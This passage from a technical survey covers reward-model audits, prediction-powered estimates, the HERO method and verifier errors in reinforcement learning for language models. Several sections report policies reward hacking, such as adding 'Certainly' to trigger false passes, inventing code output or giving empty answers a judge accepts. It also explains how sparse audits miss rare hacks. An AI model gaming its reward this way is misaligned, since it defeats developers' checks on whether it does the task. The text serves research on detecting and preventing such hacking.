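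A proposed warning sign is the pass rate among the top-scoring responses minus the overall pass rate. A negative value on one half of the data reliably predicted where a cap on $N$ would help on the other half, but ordinary ranking accuracy did about as well, so an audit should report both. These results are for a frozen policy. Reinforcement learning also moves the policy towards responses it rarely produced before, which the tail measured at the start may not include.

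### Combining scores with checks

Developers often want one number, the share of the policy's current responses that would pass the check. They could use the pass rate among the checked responses alone, but that ignores the scores of all the others. A better estimate starts from the fact that each verdict $y_i$ equals the score $f_i$ plus the residual $y_i - f_i$. The mean verdict is therefore the mean score plus the mean residual. The mean score is known for all $N$ responses, and the mean residual can be estimated from $n$ randomly chosen checks:

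$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{checked}} (y_i - f_i)$$

Survey statisticians have long used such difference estimators. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to many other statistics and to predictions from any machine-learning system.

An inaccurate reward model can make the estimate less precise, but it does not bias it. If every score were 0.1 too high, for example, every residual would be 0.1 lower and the two errors would cancel. The same is true of a poor rule for rescaling raw scores to the range from 0 to 1, so developers can use any fixed rule that they have not fitted to the same checks.

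With $\sigma_f$ for the standard deviation of the scores and $\sigma_r$ for that of the residuals, the standard error is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{n}}$$

Suppose 10,000 responses have a mean score of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and 400 random checks give a mean residual of −0.12 with a standard deviation of 0.35. The estimated pass rate is 0.80 − 0.12 = 0.68. Its standard error is

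$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0625}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.1225}{400}} \approx 0.018$$

so a 95% interval runs from about 0.645 to 0.715. Using the 400 verdicts alone would give a standard error of 0.023, and matching 0.018 would take about 700 checks. The reward model has saved some 300 checks. Scoring more responses would save hardly any more, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the residuals.

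The formula assumes the checks are roughly independent, but rollouts in the same GRPO group share a prompt, so their residuals tend to be similar. If developers used the 400 checks on 50 complete groups of eight, and residuals within a group had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would roughly double, to 0.037. Spreading the checks across prompts avoids most of this increase.

When scores say little about verdicts, adding them can make matters worse. With scores of the same spread but no relation to the verdicts, the standard error in the example would be 0.027, higher than from checks alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore add a weight $\lambda$ that sets how much the estimate relies on the proxy:

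$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{checked}} y_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{checked}} f_i\right)$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ ignores the reward model, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the estimate above. The bracket corrects for luck in the draw. If the checked responses happen to score lower than the rest, their pass rate is probably too low as well, and the estimate moves up. The weight with the smallest variance is

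$$\lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y,f)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

In the worked example, $\lambda^*$ is about 1.2 because pass rates differ between responses somewhat more than scores do, and using it barely changes the standard error. When scores are unrelated to the check results, $\lambda^*$ is zero and the estimate uses the checks alone. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the predictor is biased (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026). In practice, developers estimate $\lambda$ from the checks, and the guarantee then holds for large samples. The method also works for judges, and *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) extends it to several judges with different prices.

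All these formulas estimate how often responses pass the check. A hack that passes counts as a success, however many checks developers run.

### Unequal audit rates

Developers may prefer to check some responses more often than others, such as those with high scores. The plain average of the residuals is then a biased estimate of the overall mean. Suppose the top-scoring 1,000 of the 10,000 responses have a mean residual of −0.30 and the other 9,000 have a mean of −0.10, so the overall mean is −0.12. If developers check 200 responses from each group, the plain average is −0.20, and the estimated pass rate is 0.60 instead of 0.68.

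More checks do not remove this bias. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, studied a judge that scores every case while humans audit selected ones, and proved that a plain average of the audited outcomes can stay biased even with infinitely many audits. The remedy is to weight each residual by the inverse of its audit rate. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, write the estimate as

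$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f_i + \frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}(y_i - f_i)\right]$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability of checking response $i$, and $\xi_i$ is 1 if developers check it and 0 otherwise. A response with an audit rate of 20% counts five times when it is checked and not at all otherwise, so on average it counts once. In the example, each check in the top set has a weight of 5 and each check in the other set a weight of 45. The weighted mean residual is −0.12, and the estimate returns to 0.68.

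Low audit rates make the estimate unstable. Its variance includes the average of $c_i/\pi_i$, where $c_i$ is the expected squared residual and $\pi_i$ is the audit rate, and this grows without limit as $\pi_i$ approaches zero. If a response with an audit rate of 0.1% scores 1 and fails its check, that single result lowers the estimate for all 10,000 responses by 0.10. A common rule sets the audit rate in proportion to the predictor's uncertainty. This carries the same risk for reward models, because a successful hack is likely to score high, and the rule would check a response scored 0.98 only a twenty-fifth as often as one scored 0.5.

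The method fails when some responses have an audit rate of zero. The correction for those responses is always zero, so any error in their scores stays in the estimate. A response has an audit rate of zero if developers check only high scores and its score is low, if the test crashes on long programs like it, or if its prompt has no test. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 responses cannot be checked, and 68% of the others pass. The overall pass rate could be anywhere from 54% to 74%, and further checks on the other 8,000 will not narrow that range. Developers can narrow it only by assuming that the reward model's errors are similar in both sets.

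### Finding rare failures

An estimate of the average can easily miss a new hack. If 1% of responses are hacks with a score of 1, they lower the mean residual by only 0.01, less than the standard error in the worked example. What matters here is whether the audit includes any of them. If a hack makes up a fraction $h$ of responses and always fails the check, $n$ random checks include at least one case with probability

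$$1-(1-h)^n$$

With 300 checks, the chance of catching a hack that appears in 1% of responses is 95%, but for one that appears in 0.1% it is only 26%. Reaching 95% for the rarer hack takes about 3,000 checks. If $n$ checks find no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$. Finding no failures in 400 responses is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 0.75%, or 75 failures in 10,000 responses.

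An audit can include a hack without the auditor recognising it. When a third of all responses fail for ordinary reasons, four hacks among 128 failures don't stand out. Sorting the failures by score helps, because training will reinforce the ones with high scores.

A rare hack may do little harm at first. Shang and colleagues prove that wrong rewards for sufficiently improbable responses barely change the result of training. But the initial probability allowed by their theorem shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so the theorem covers a long run only if those responses are much less probable at the start. In best-of-$N$ sampling, a rare flaw can matter more as $N$ grows. According to Gui and colleagues, a flaw confined to the top fraction $\delta$ of scores can change the pass rate by at most $1-(1-\delta)^N$. For a flaw in the top 0.1%, this limit is under one percentage point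 at $N = 8$ and about 63 points at $N = 1{,}000$. Good results at a small $N$ therefore do not show that a larger $N$ is safe.

### When the policy moves

The prediction-powered estimate assumes that the checked responses come from the same distribution as the rest, but this distribution keeps changing during training. Suppose an early audit finds a mean score of 0.80 and a mean residual of −0.12, which gives a pass rate of 0.68. Later the mean score has risen to 0.90, but the policy has learned to exploit the reward model and the mean residual is now −0.30. Applying the old correction gives a pass rate of 0.78, an apparent improvement, while the true rate has fallen to 0.60. Coste and colleagues, among others, found that true performance rises and then falls when a policy is trained against a learned reward model, so an audit made during the rise will look reassuring.

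A fixed test set has the same weakness. It lets developers compare reward models on identical responses before training begins, but it cannot include a hack the policy hasn't discovered yet. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that training applies the reward model only to the training prompts and the current policy's outputs, so accuracy on other prompts and outputs may mislead. Developers need to check fresh rollouts to measure the current error.

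Repeating the audit makes false alarms more likely. If each audit has a 5% chance of a false alarm, twenty independent audits of a sound run have a 64% chance of at least one. Dividing the 5% among the twenty audits keeps the overall chance at or below 5%, but makes the intervals about 54% wider. Choosing the checkpoint with the best audit result also biases its estimated pass rate upward. If twenty checkpoints were equally good, the highest estimate would exceed the true pass rate by nearly two standard errors on average, or about 0.03 in the worked example.

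Stopping an audit as soon as the result looks good also raises error rates. Ao and colleagues avoid this with confidence sequences, intervals that remain valid however often developers look at them and whenever they stop. Their sequences also allow audit rates that depend on earlier results, and verdicts that arrive late. But each sequence estimates a fixed quantity, so it suits the audit of a single checkpoint and does not make old checks valid for a policy that has since changed.

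### Do fixed tests predict training results?

Researchers usually evaluate reward models on fixed test sets because training a policy with each candidate takes a lot of compute. Early evidence that test results predict policy quality was mixed. In synthetic experiments, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it.

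*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark that tests reward models and language-model judges against human preferences and verifiable answers. The verifiable part has 32 responses to each of 2,555 prompts on general knowledge, mathematics, science, code and instruction following. Given one correct and one incorrect response, the best reward model preferred the correct one only 69% of the time on average.

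To see whether such scores predict training results, Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to choose training pairs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and collected 12,190 votes on the resulting policies from users of Chatbot Arena, a site for blind comparisons. Their evaluations had a correlation of 0.77 with the users' ratings, but with only nine reward models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Accuracy on human preferences predicted the ratings better than accuracy on verifiable answers, which on average had a correlation of about 0.6, based on the published figures. A reward model's results in its weakest categories predicted the ratings better than its average did, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak area. The training method used a fixed set of responses, so the experiment is weak evidence about reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps producing new ones.

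*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well benchmark scores predict a reward model's results in best-of-16 sampling and in PPO training. The benchmark mostly asks the reward model to pick the one acceptable response out of four. Across 113 reward models, scores had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results. They predicted PPO results much less well in a test of 17 reward models. The benchmark identified the weak ones, but all those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 led to similar results, provided they matched the policy. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different model lineage than the policy or had learned from different prompts, even if its benchmark score was high. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good score is necessary but not sufficient for good PPO results.

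In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on medical, legal and financial tasks, using various judges that applied written rubrics. They measured each judge's agreement with stronger language models by $F_1$, which combines the share of its positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. Very weak judges sometimes harmed training. On the hard medical tasks, training on the weak judge LFM2 24B left the smallest policy well below its starting score, while the largest policy still improved. Among the other judges, agreement did not reliably predict how well the trained policy would do. On the same tasks, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an $F_1$ of about 0.76, but training on Gemma gave one of the best policies, while training on Qwen3 8B left the policy worse than before. The stronger models were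 the reference for both agreement and the final scores, so the study could not detect any bias they share with a judge.

Plesner and colleagues give two reasons why a judge's agreement score may not predict how well it works in training. $F_1$ treats all criteria equally, whereas the reward weights them and GRPO then compares the totals within each group. They also measured agreement on a fixed set of responses, so they could not measure the errors a judge makes once the policy has changed.

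## Combining both signals when every response is checked

Comparing a final answer with a known result takes very little compute compared with generating the response, so in mathematics developers can usually check every rollout instead of estimating the reward model's error from a sample. They must still decide how to combine the check's verdict and the reward model's score into one reward. The verdict alone would work, but it gives no gradient when every response in a group passes or every one fails, and it doesn't distinguish a clear solution from a muddled one. The reward model's score can separate responses that have the same verdict, provided its errors do not override the check.

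### Three ways to combine a verdict and a score

Suppose the policy generates four responses to one prompt. Responses A and B pass the check, and C and D fail. The reward model gives C the highest score. Let $v$ be a response's verdict (1 for pass, 0 for fail) and $s$ its reward model score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

- A *weighted sum* uses the reward $wv + (1-w)s$, where $w$ is the weight on the check.
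- A *gate* uses $v \times s$, so a failing response earns nothing.
- *Separate ranges* put passing responses between 0.9 and 1.1 and failing ones between −0.1 and 0.1. The score only decides the position within the range.

The last three columns give each response's reward, followed by its GRPO advantage.

| Response | Check | Score | Weighted sum, $w = 0.3$ | Gate | Separate ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
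| A | Pass | 0.80 | 0.86 (1.25) | 0.80 (1.61) | 1.10 (1.18) |
| B | Pass | 0.30 | 0.51 (−0.10) | 0.30 (0.08) | 0.90 (0.78) |
| C | Fail | 0.90 | 0.63 (0.36) | 0 (−0.84) | 0.10 (−0.78) |
| D | Fail | 0.20 | 0.14 (−1.52) | 0 (−0.84) | −0.10 (−1.18) |

With the weighted sum, training makes the failing response C more likely and the passing response B less likely. A failing response outranks a passing one whenever its lead in score satisfies

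$$s_{\text{fail}} - s_{\text{pass}} > \frac{w}{1-w}$$

At $w = 0.3$ the threshold is 0.43, and C's lead of 0.60 over B exceeds it. At $w = 0.5$ the threshold is 1, and the lead can't exceed that when scores are between 0 and 1. Raw reward-model scores have no such limit, so even with a weight of 0.9 on the check, a failing response can outrank a passing one if it leads by more than nine points. Even at a safe weight, the reward model still influences how training treats failing responses. At $w = 0.5$ the four responses are in an acceptable order, but C's advantage is only −0.26, compared with −1.45 for D, so training barely discourages the response that the reward model overrates.

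The gate never ranks a failing response above a passing one, as long as scores are positive. But a passing response with a low score receives little more reward than a failing one. B's advantage is close to zero, and it would be negative if A had scored above 0.90. When all four responses fail, the gate gives them all zero reward, so the policy learns nothing from them.

Separate ranges keep a gap of at least 0.8 between every pass and every failure, and they still produce a gradient when all responses fail. That gradient comes entirely from the reward model, which may score the most persuasive hack highest. Narrowing the range does not help in this case if GRPO divides by the standard deviation, because failing responses spread between −0.1 and 0.1 get the same advantages as they would between −1 and 1. The width matters when a group contains both passes and failures, or when the algorithm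 leaves out the division, as Dr. GRPO does.

### HERO

In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) built Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization (HERO), a training method based on separate ranges. They tested it on mathematics with a learned reward model and a rule-based answer check.

For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses, and every response gets a verdict and a reward-model score $r$. HERO splits the group by verdict and rescales the scores within each part:

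$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\,\dfrac{r - \min r}{\max r - \min r + \epsilon} & \text{if the check fails} \\[2ex] (1-\beta) + 2\beta\,\dfrac{r - \min r}{\max r - \min r + \epsilon} & \text{if it passes} \end{cases}$$

The minimum and maximum cover only responses with the same verdict, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The best-scored failure therefore gets almost $\alpha$ and the worst gets $-\alpha$. Tao and colleagues call this step *stratified normalisation*. They set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.05 for problems whose answers are easy to check and to 0.1 for the others. Because the step uses only relative scores, two passing responses that score 7.00 and 7.01 can end up at opposite ends of the range.

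HERO then multiplies every reward for the prompt by a weight:

$$w(\sigma) = w_{\min} + (w_{\max} - w_{\min})\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\sigma - \bar\sigma)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward model's scores for that prompt, and $\bar\sigma$ is its running average over prompts. With the main text's settings of 0.5, 2 and 5 for $w_{\min}$, $w_{\max}$ and $k$, the weight is 1.25 for a prompt with average spread, 1.89 when the spread is half a point above average, and 0.61 when it is half a point below. The appendix gives settings of 0.4, 3 and 6 instead. Tao and colleagues reason that widely spread scores mark the prompts the model can learn most from, although a wide spread could also come from errors in the reward model.

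As written, the formula multiplies every reward in a group by the same weight, which has no effect because GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels it. The weight can only matter if training omits that division or applies the weight to the advantages afterwards. The paper calls this step "variance-aware advantage reweighting", which suggests the latter.

#### Training and results

Tao and colleagues had a model solve 40,000 problems from OpenMathReasoning, a public collection, and ran the check on its answers. For training, they drew 2,000 "easy-to-verify" problems from those whose answers passed and 2,000 "hard-to-verify" problems from those whose answers failed, and made a mixed set with 1,000 of each. The labels are rough, since an answer can fail because it is wrong or because the check cannot read its format.

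Qwen3-4B-Base was briefly fine-tuned on its own correct solutions, then trained separately with each of three rewards: the reward model AceMath-7B-RM alone, the check alone, and HERO. Four test sets had answers that a program could grade. For two others, HardVerify-Math and TextBookReasoning, GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Training problems | Reward | Easy-to-verify tests | Hard-to-verify tests |
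|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| Easy to verify | Reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| | Check | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | Reward model | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| | Check | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Reward model | 55.1 | 54.0 |
| | Check | 56.1 | 58.9 |
| | HERO | 58.8 | 64.1 |

HERO had the best average in every setting, and its largest gains came from training on easy-to-verify problems. After training on hard-to-verify problems, its lead over the reward model shrank to 1.7 points on the easy-to-verify tests and 2.8 points on the hard-to-verify tests. Training with the check alone left the policy slightly below its starting score on the easy-to-verify tests. HERO also had the best averages with a second policy, OctoThinker-8B. After training on easy-to-verify problems, for example, it averaged 40.1% on the easy-to-verify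 tests with HERO, 38.1% with the reward model and 37.6% with the check.

One of these comparisons changed between versions of the paper. In Tao and colleagues' October 2025 version, training on hard-to-verify problems with the check alone averaged 42.6% on the easy-to-verify tests, which gave HERO a lead of 14.2 points. But the four scores printed beside that average have a mean of 56.1%, and they match the row for mixed training. The conference version has different scores, which correctly average 47.4%, and HERO's lead falls to 9.4 points. The reward model's four scores are still identical for hard-to-verify and mixed training.

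The reward-model baseline is also less stable than it appears in the results table. In a separate plot of training on hard-to-verify problems, the average reward rose from below 5 to over 30 in the first 100 steps. But accuracy on MATH500, one of the four easy-to-verify tests, fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and roughly zero at step 150. The table gives 79.6% on MATH500 for the same kind of training, presumably from a checkpoint before the collapse. Developers could only have chosen that checkpoint by comparing the model's answers with known correct ones.

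#### Which parts of HERO matter

Tao and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method while training Qwen3-4B-Base on easy-to-verify problems.

| Reward | Easy-to-verify tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Check alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Weighted sum, 0.1 on the check | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Weighted sum, 0.5 on the check | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Weighted sum, 0.9 on the check | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| HERO, no score differences within either range | 59.4 | 62.2 |
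| HERO, score differences among passes only | 60.3 | 65.2 |
| HERO, score differences among failures only | 61.4 | 68.4 |
| HERO, no prompt weights | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |
| HERO with a 72-billion-parameter reward model | 62.8 | 71.4 |

Adding the reward model's score to the check in a weighted sum did not meaningfully improve on the check alone, even with the best weighting. Ranking the failures helped more than ranking the passes, which fits the argument about tied groups, since the check provides no gradient when every response in a group fails. Widening both ranges from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the easy-to-verify average from 62.0% to 59.4%. With mixed training problems, where more groups fail entirely, a middle width of 0.1 worked best.

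HardVerify-Math has 250 problems, and the policy answered each one once, so the standard error of each score is about three points. HERO's 12-point lead over the check alone is clearly larger than that, but the 3.8-point gain credited to prompt weighting may not be, and the difference between the two reward models is not.

At one step of the easy-to-verify run, Tao and colleagues also measured how well the reward model agreed with the check, computing AUROC separately for each prompt that had both passing and failing responses. The mean was 0.79 and the median 0.92. About 57% of prompts reached 0.9 or more, while 14% fell between 0.4 and 0.6, which is close to chance. Measuring within prompts is right for GRPO, and a median of 0.92 is high. But AUROC measures how well the scores separate passes from failures, and HERO already uses the check for that. HERO uses the scores to order responses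 with the same verdict, which this AUROC doesn't measure. The problems were also of the kind AceMath was trained on, so agreement may be lower elsewhere.

### Scores for individual steps

A *process reward model* scores each step of a response. These scores can supplement a verdict on the final answer by indicating where the reasoning went wrong. But adding them up can give a wrong solution a higher reward than a correct one. Suppose a good step earns 1, a poor step −1 and a correct final answer 1. A correct solution with four good steps then earns 5, while a wrong solution with eight good steps and two poor ones earns 6.

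Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, looked for this incentive in VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 responses to 5,750 questions, with every step labelled 1 or −1. They found the highest total reward for each question. Correct responses with that total made up 7.4% of the dataset and wrong ones 3.2%, so about 30% of the top-scoring responses had the wrong answer. Another 44.8% of the dataset were correct responses with a lower total. For many of these, a longer correct response presumably scored higher, so the incentive favours longer responses as well as wrong ones.

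Their simplest remedy subtracts a response's average step score from each of its steps:

$$F'_t = F_t - \bar F$$

The adjusted step scores add up to zero, so the total equals the reward for the final answer. In the example, the correct solution now earns 1 and the wrong one 0. An algorithm that credits each step separately can still learn from the differences between steps. The step scores have no effect if the algorithm instead computes one advantage from the total, as GRPO does when it scores whole responses. Another method raises every correct response to the same total and keeps every wrong one below it. Both methods eliminated all the misordered responses in the dataset, as their formulas guarantee.

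Forbes and colleagues did not train a policy, so their evidence is about the incentive, not how strongly a policy responds to it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checks, lists a training run that used a process reward model as the outcome reward, in which accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 71% to 31%. That run did not combine step scores with a check, and doing so might have limited the drop.

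### When the check itself is wrong

The designs so far assume that the check's verdict is correct, but real checks make two kinds of error. A *false pass* accepts a wrong response, and a *false failure* rejects a correct one. These are errors by the check, whereas the false-pass rate in the previous section described responses that the reward model scored highly but the check rejected. Below, $\rho_0$ is the share of wrong responses that pass, and $\rho_1$ is the share of correct responses that fail.

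The errors of answer-matching programs are mostly false failures. For example, a program may not recognise 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the mathematics answers that such programs accept are correct, but the programs reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average, and 42% to 65% on general science questions. Results also depend heavily on settings, as four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same equivalent rewrites. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that over 38% of rejected answers to a large set of mathematics problems were correct. That figure is a share of the rejected answers, so it is not the false-failure rate $\rho_1$.

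Unit tests are more prone to false passes, because a few tests cannot exercise every part of a program, but they can also fail correct programs. SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks from real projects, has both problems. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit that found tests rejecting correct solutions. Used as a training reward, such a test would give a correct repair the same zero as a broken one and push the policy towards whatever unstated detail the test requires. Gupta and Joshi report that, on 28.5% of sampled tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be incorrect but still passed. Adding tests does not reliably help, since 62% of the extra tests that language models wrote to close such gaps were defective and rejected the reference solution.

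#### Correcting for random errors

Errors do least damage when they are random, meaning that each correct response has the same chance of failing and each wrong response the same chance of passing. Suppose $\rho_0 = 0.1$ and $\rho_1 = 0.2$. A correct response passes 80% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time, so on average a correct response still earns 0.7 more. In general the difference is

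$$J = 1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1$$

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed when such noise only slows learning and when it reverses learning. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the policy learns more slowly when $J$ is positive, drifts when it is zero and gets worse when it is negative. In experiments on code, false passes did more harm than false failures at the same $J$. Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with rewards flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 76% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were flipped for 30% of questions.

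Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, proposed two corrections. Their *backward correction* replaces the verdict $\tilde R$ with

$$\hat R = \frac{\tilde R - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}$$

With the rates above, the corrected reward is $0.9/0.7 = 1.29$ for a pass and $-0.1/0.7 = -0.14$ for a failure. A correct response receives $0.8 \times 1.29 - 0.2 \times 0.14 = 1$ on average, and a wrong one receives $0.1 \times 1.29 - 0.9 \times 0.14 = 0$, the same averages as with a perfect check. The correction requires knowing both error rates, and it magnifies noise when $J$ is small.

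The *forward correction* needs only the false-failure rate, $\rho_1 = 0.2$. It multiplies the gradient of a passing response by $\rho_1$ and that of a failing response by $\rho_1 - 1 = -0.8$. A correct response then has an average weight of $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$, and a wrong one has $0.1 \times 0.2 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = -0.7$. Training therefore lowers the probability of wrong responses, which raises the probability of correct ones.

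Neither correction has any effect if it is used as an ordinary reward in GRPO, because both only shift and rescale the verdict. GRPO undoes this when it subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation. A group with two passes and two failures gets advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1 with or without the correction. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected numbers directly as the advantages.

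That substitution may explain much of the benefit. The forward weight is the verdict minus a fixed baseline of 0.8, and a fixed baseline does not change the expected policy gradient. If errors are random, the uncorrected gradient already points in the right direction on average, but at 0.7 times its proper length. The forward weight does change the noise and size of the updates, and tied groups no longer give an update of zero. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the correction as "effectively a change in learning rate". The forward correction also worked about equally well for assumed false-failure rates around the true value of 0.2, which fits this explanation.

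The measured gains are nonetheless large. When trained with injected reward errors whose rate depended on the answer's format, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 17.6% across six mathematics tests, below its starting score of 20.3%. The backward correction raised the average to 31.2%, and the forward correction raised it to 31.9%. These experiments used the faulty check as the only reward, so they did not directly test learned reward models, whose scores are not pass or fail and whose errors depend strongly on the response.

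Cai and colleagues estimate the false-failure rate by sending a random sample of rejected answers to a small language-model judge. Suppose 600 of 1,000 responses pass and 400 fail. If the judge checks 40 of the failures and finds 8 correct, about 80 of the 400 were probably correct. The estimated rate is $80/(600+80)$, or about 12%, assuming that the judge is right and that every response that passed is correct.

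#### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

An error is *systematic* when it depends on a property of the prompt or response, such as a keyword or a format. The policy can then learn to avoid or trigger the error, which changes how often it occurs during training. Egashira and colleagues studied this by adding systematic errors to a perfect check for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and compared the reward with true accuracy at every step.

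Systematic false failures did little lasting harm. When the check rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting mark, the policy stopped using the mark and then learned almost as well as with a perfect check. Moderate random errors, whether false passes or false failures, also mainly delayed learning.

False passes were more dangerous. When the check accepted answers that were close to the right number, nearly every wrong answer passed by about step 50. Responses within a group were then tied, so learning stalled. When the check accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the policy put the word in front of mostly sound reasoning, and accuracy levelled off at 64%, compared with 86% under the perfect check. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6% because the policy learned to write Python-like code and invent its output instead of doing the arithmetic.

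The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. A trigger that was rare at first could cause complete collapse. In another comparison, accepting errors on only one side of the right answer led to collapse, while accepting them on both sides led only to a plateau, despite producing more false passes. According to Gupta and Joshi, the damage depended on how common the trigger was at the start and how much advantage it brought. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

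These triggers were artificial. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) instead studies false passes already present in a deployed code test suite. Such errors do not always do serious harm. Gupta and Joshi list an experiment in which leaky unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.2 points.

### When the reward model should overrule the check

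The three designs differ in how the reward model can affect the final reward. In a weighted sum, it can raise a failure above a pass. With a gate, it can reduce the reward for a pass, which is useful if the pass was false, but it cannot raise the reward for a failure. With separate ranges of 0.1, a false pass still gets at least 0.9 and a correct response that wrongly fails gets at most 0.1, so every pass gets a higher reward than every failure.

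The best way to combine the signals depends on whether the check is more likely to accept wrong responses or reject correct ones. Answer matching rarely accepts a wrong answer, so if the reward model overrules the check at all, it should overrule only failures. When unit tests cover little, a pass is less reliable than a failure, and a gate works better. The gate still assumes that the reward model can tell a false pass from a real one.

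Data from Tao and colleagues can be used to estimate how often overruling a failed check would be right. They collected 750 answers to hard-to-verify problems and compared several rule-based checks with AceMath, counting a score above a threshold as a pass. The reported rates imply that about 52% of the answers were correct. The best check accepted 68% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones, so out of 1,000 answers it would reject 163 correct and 484 wrong ones. At a threshold of 7, AceMath accepted 62% of correct answers and 18% of wrong ones. If those rates also hold for the answers the check rejects, AceMath would accept 102 of the correct ones and 88 of the wrong ones, and overruling the check would be right only 54% of the time. At a threshold of 1, overruling would be right 40% of the time.

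The strictest check accepted only 10% of correct answers. So many of its rejections were mistakes that overruling them at a threshold of 7 would be right 77% of the time. Before developers let a reward model overturn failures, they therefore need to know what share of those failures are false and what the reward model's error rates are on similar responses. Those rates vary widely. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which AceMath accepted only 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of correct ones, but the wrong answers were artificial corruptions.

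Training experiments with a judge in the same role have had mixed results. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing false failures in the *TinyV* study raised average accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%. Cai and colleagues used the TinyV judge to recheck answers that their rule-based check had rejected, and got less encouraging results. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Policy | Check alone | Judge alone | Judge may overturn failures | Judge plus forward correction |
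|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Letting the judge overturn failures lowered the average for three of the four policies. Using the judge's disagreements to estimate an error rate worked better in every case. However, the forward correction also changes how GRPO treats each group, so the gain may not come from the estimate.

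A rule that is right slightly more than half the time at the start is likely to become less accurate during training. Each time the reward model overturns the rejection of a wrong answer, that answer receives a full reward, and the policy learns to produce more like it. Policies can exploit judges in the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 5 of 10 runs trained against a pass-or-fail judge collapsed on mathematics problems, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

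HERO takes a more limited risk because its reward model never overturns a verdict in a group with both passing and failing responses. When every response fails, however, the reward model determines the whole update. This helps when the reference answer is wrong or the check cannot read the expected format, since all the correct responses to a prompt may then fail together. It does harm when all the responses are wrong and the reward model prefers the most convincing one. The verdicts are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a better check or a human reviewer. Good candidates for this extra review are responses that the reward model scores highly in groups where every response fails.

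## Which responses to check, and what to do with a caught error

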